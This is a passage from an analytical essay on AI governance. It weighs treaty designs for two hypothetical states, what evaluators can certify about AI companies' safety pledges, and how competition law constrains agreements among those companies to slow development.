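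Governments have reason to act before AI is close to being dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when that will be. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which is harder. According to the draft, the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much, but by September 2026 Amodei was saying that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. This strengthens the argument for acting early, but it also weakens the draft. Estmark could keep every training limit and still run thousands of copies of an existing model on banned research, unless inspectors could tell that work from ordinary use.

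Some readers will instead think the draft too permissive because it leaves the chips in existence. A state that expelled the inspectors could quickly begin a huge training run. If the parties had dismantled the chip industry, that state might need a decade or more to rebuild it. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI. Their choice depends on the monitoring working and on other states acting fast.

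The draft would also give governments new ways to watch researchers, which an authoritarian state could abuse. The authors reply that superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This will persuade readers who think superintelligence is close, but those who think it is decades away will see the added surveillance as a certain harm and the protection against concentrated power as a speculative benefit.

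### What can companies promise one another?

Companies can use some of the same tools, with an evaluator in place of an inspector. The evaluator can certify different things for different promises, as the table illustrates.

| Promise | What an embedded evaluator could certify | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Test each model before release | The company tested the same version that it released | Whether the tests would reveal the danger |
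| Keep training below a limit | Recorded use of the clusters the evaluator can see | Computing that the company rents elsewhere |
| Stop using AI to design better AI | Permissions, logs and the projects staff describe | A project under another name |

A certificate should state the period it covers, the systems the evaluator examined, and any access the company refused. An evaluator can defend a statement like "We found no breach in the records of these four clusters between January and March," but it is much riskier to certify that "the company has slowed down."

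A company that fears falling behind may promise to slow down only if its rivals do. Such pledges can easily leave each company waiting for the others to slow down first. An independent body could solve this by holding signed pledges that take effect once every major company has signed.

The condition must also tolerate small problems. Suppose six companies each require clean certificates from the other five, and each rival has an independent 95% chance of getting one every quarter. The chance that a company's condition holds is then 0.95^5, or 77%, in a given quarter and only 36% over a whole year. A late or disputed certificate would often release everyone. The pledge should allow time to correct a problem and, like the 1930 naval treaty, limit the others to a proportionate response.

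### Where competition law gets in the way

An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule that expressly covers limits on technical development.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition is harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by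 revealing the cartel. The carmakers were holding back a public benefit, whereas AI companies would say they were holding back a danger, but the case shows that regulators can treat an agreement about the pace of technology as a cartel.

Even a public offer can carry antitrust risk. In a 2004 call with investors, Valassis, an American company that prints advertising inserts, set out how it would end a price war if its main rival cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. "We will slow down if OpenAI does" isn't an offer about prices, but a cautious lawyer would notice that it also depends on a rival's cooperation.

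Companies can take some steps with less antitrust risk. They can generally develop common safety tests, share information about security flaws, and give the same evaluator access, provided that the evaluator doesn't pass one company's release plans to another. Each can also decide on its own to slow down. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the rules they want would reduce competition.

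Companies that want to actually limit their pace would be safest with a law that sets the limit or exempts their agreement. The US Department of Justice can also review a plan in advance and say whether it currently intends to challenge it, but its answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or European regulators. The European treaty allows some restrictive agreements that bring wider benefits, but the companies would have to show that customers get a fair share of those benefits and that the restriction is necessary. This could be hard if the main benefit is avoiding a catastrophe whose probability is disputed.

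### The four clauses, drafted twice

Norland and Estmark could write their agreement as one indivisible package. The inventory, training, research and military clauses become Articles 1 to 4, and Article 5 ties them together:

> A party with reasonable grounds to believe that the other has breached any article may suspend all four on 30 days' notice.

They could instead sign a treaty with a verified core, and a separate political declaration on the same day. The treaty would contain these articles:

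1. Each state declares its chips and admits inspectors.
2. Each state declares its large training runs and uses only approved methods in them. This article takes effect when the monitoring passes a joint test.
3. Each state stops the banned research. This article stays dormant until inspectors have a way to check it that passes a similar test.
4. A proven breach of an active article leads to extra inspections within days, then to lower chip sales, and finally to suspension. Neither state may restrict inspections because of a suspected breach of the declaration.

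In the declaration, both governments promise to stop the research and keep humans in charge of military decisions. Either may suspend the declaration if the other breaks the treaty. The link therefore runs one way, and a failure of the core can end the promises, but a quarrel about the promises can't end the core. A schedule explains how much each clean report is worth:

| Clause | Assurance at signature | What a clean report means |
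|---|---|---|
| Inventory | High at declared sites, moderate elsewhere | Few large stocks of chips are missing |
| Training | Low until the monitoring passes its test | After that, declared chips did no large banned run |
| Research | Low | Nobody found anything, which is weak evidence |
| Military | Very low | Almost nothing |

Suppose inspectors find 4,000 undeclared chips in an Estmark warehouse, with delivery papers that rule out a clerical error. Under the package, Norland can threaten to end the whole agreement, which gives Estmark a strong reason to hand the chips over. But if Estmark refuses and Norland carries out the threat, Norland can no longer monitor Estmark's other chips, just when it has most reason to. Under the core treaty, inspectors stay, seal the warehouse and search similar sites while Norland cuts its chip sales. Because this punishment is milder, Estmark may decide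 that 4,000 chips were worth the risk.

Suppose a former employee tells Norland that an Estmark laboratory has restarted the banned research. Using the earlier figures for rumours and interviews, Norland raises its estimate of the chance of cheating from 10% to 25%. Under the package, the two governments will argue about whether 25% is "reasonable grounds". If Norland acts on such alarms, the agreement probably won't last. With a 10% chance of a false alarm each year on research and another 10% on military use, the package has only a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting through five years without a false alarm. If Norland ignores the alarms, Estmark learns that it can break the research clause without consequences.

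The core treaty handles this case better if Estmark is innocent. Norland can demand an explanation, ask for a voluntary visit and reduce chip sales slightly, while the chip counts continue. If Estmark is guilty, it loses very little and may refuse the visit. Norland's main protection is that Estmark can't use the new method in a large declared run without exposing it, so the secret team has to rely on hidden chips or runs too small to declare.

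Finally, suppose scientists develop software that can recognise the banned experiments from the records of small groups of chips. Under the package, the research stop is already law, so the two states only need to agree on the new inspections. But the package doesn't oblige Estmark to accept them, and Norland's only real leverage is a threat to suspend all four clauses.

Under the core treaty, the software goes straight to a test. Independent experts stage 20 violations, and Article 3 takes effect if the software finds at least 18, with few false alarms at compliant sites. Software that catches 70% of violations would have less than a 4% chance of finding 18, but software that catches 90% would still fail about a third of the time, so the treaty should allow a second attempt. Both legislatures approved Article 3 when they ratified the treaty, so neither has to vote again. Estmark could still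 obstruct the test. It might do so to protect legitimate secrets, but Norland would have to consider the possibility that Estmark was hiding a laboratory.
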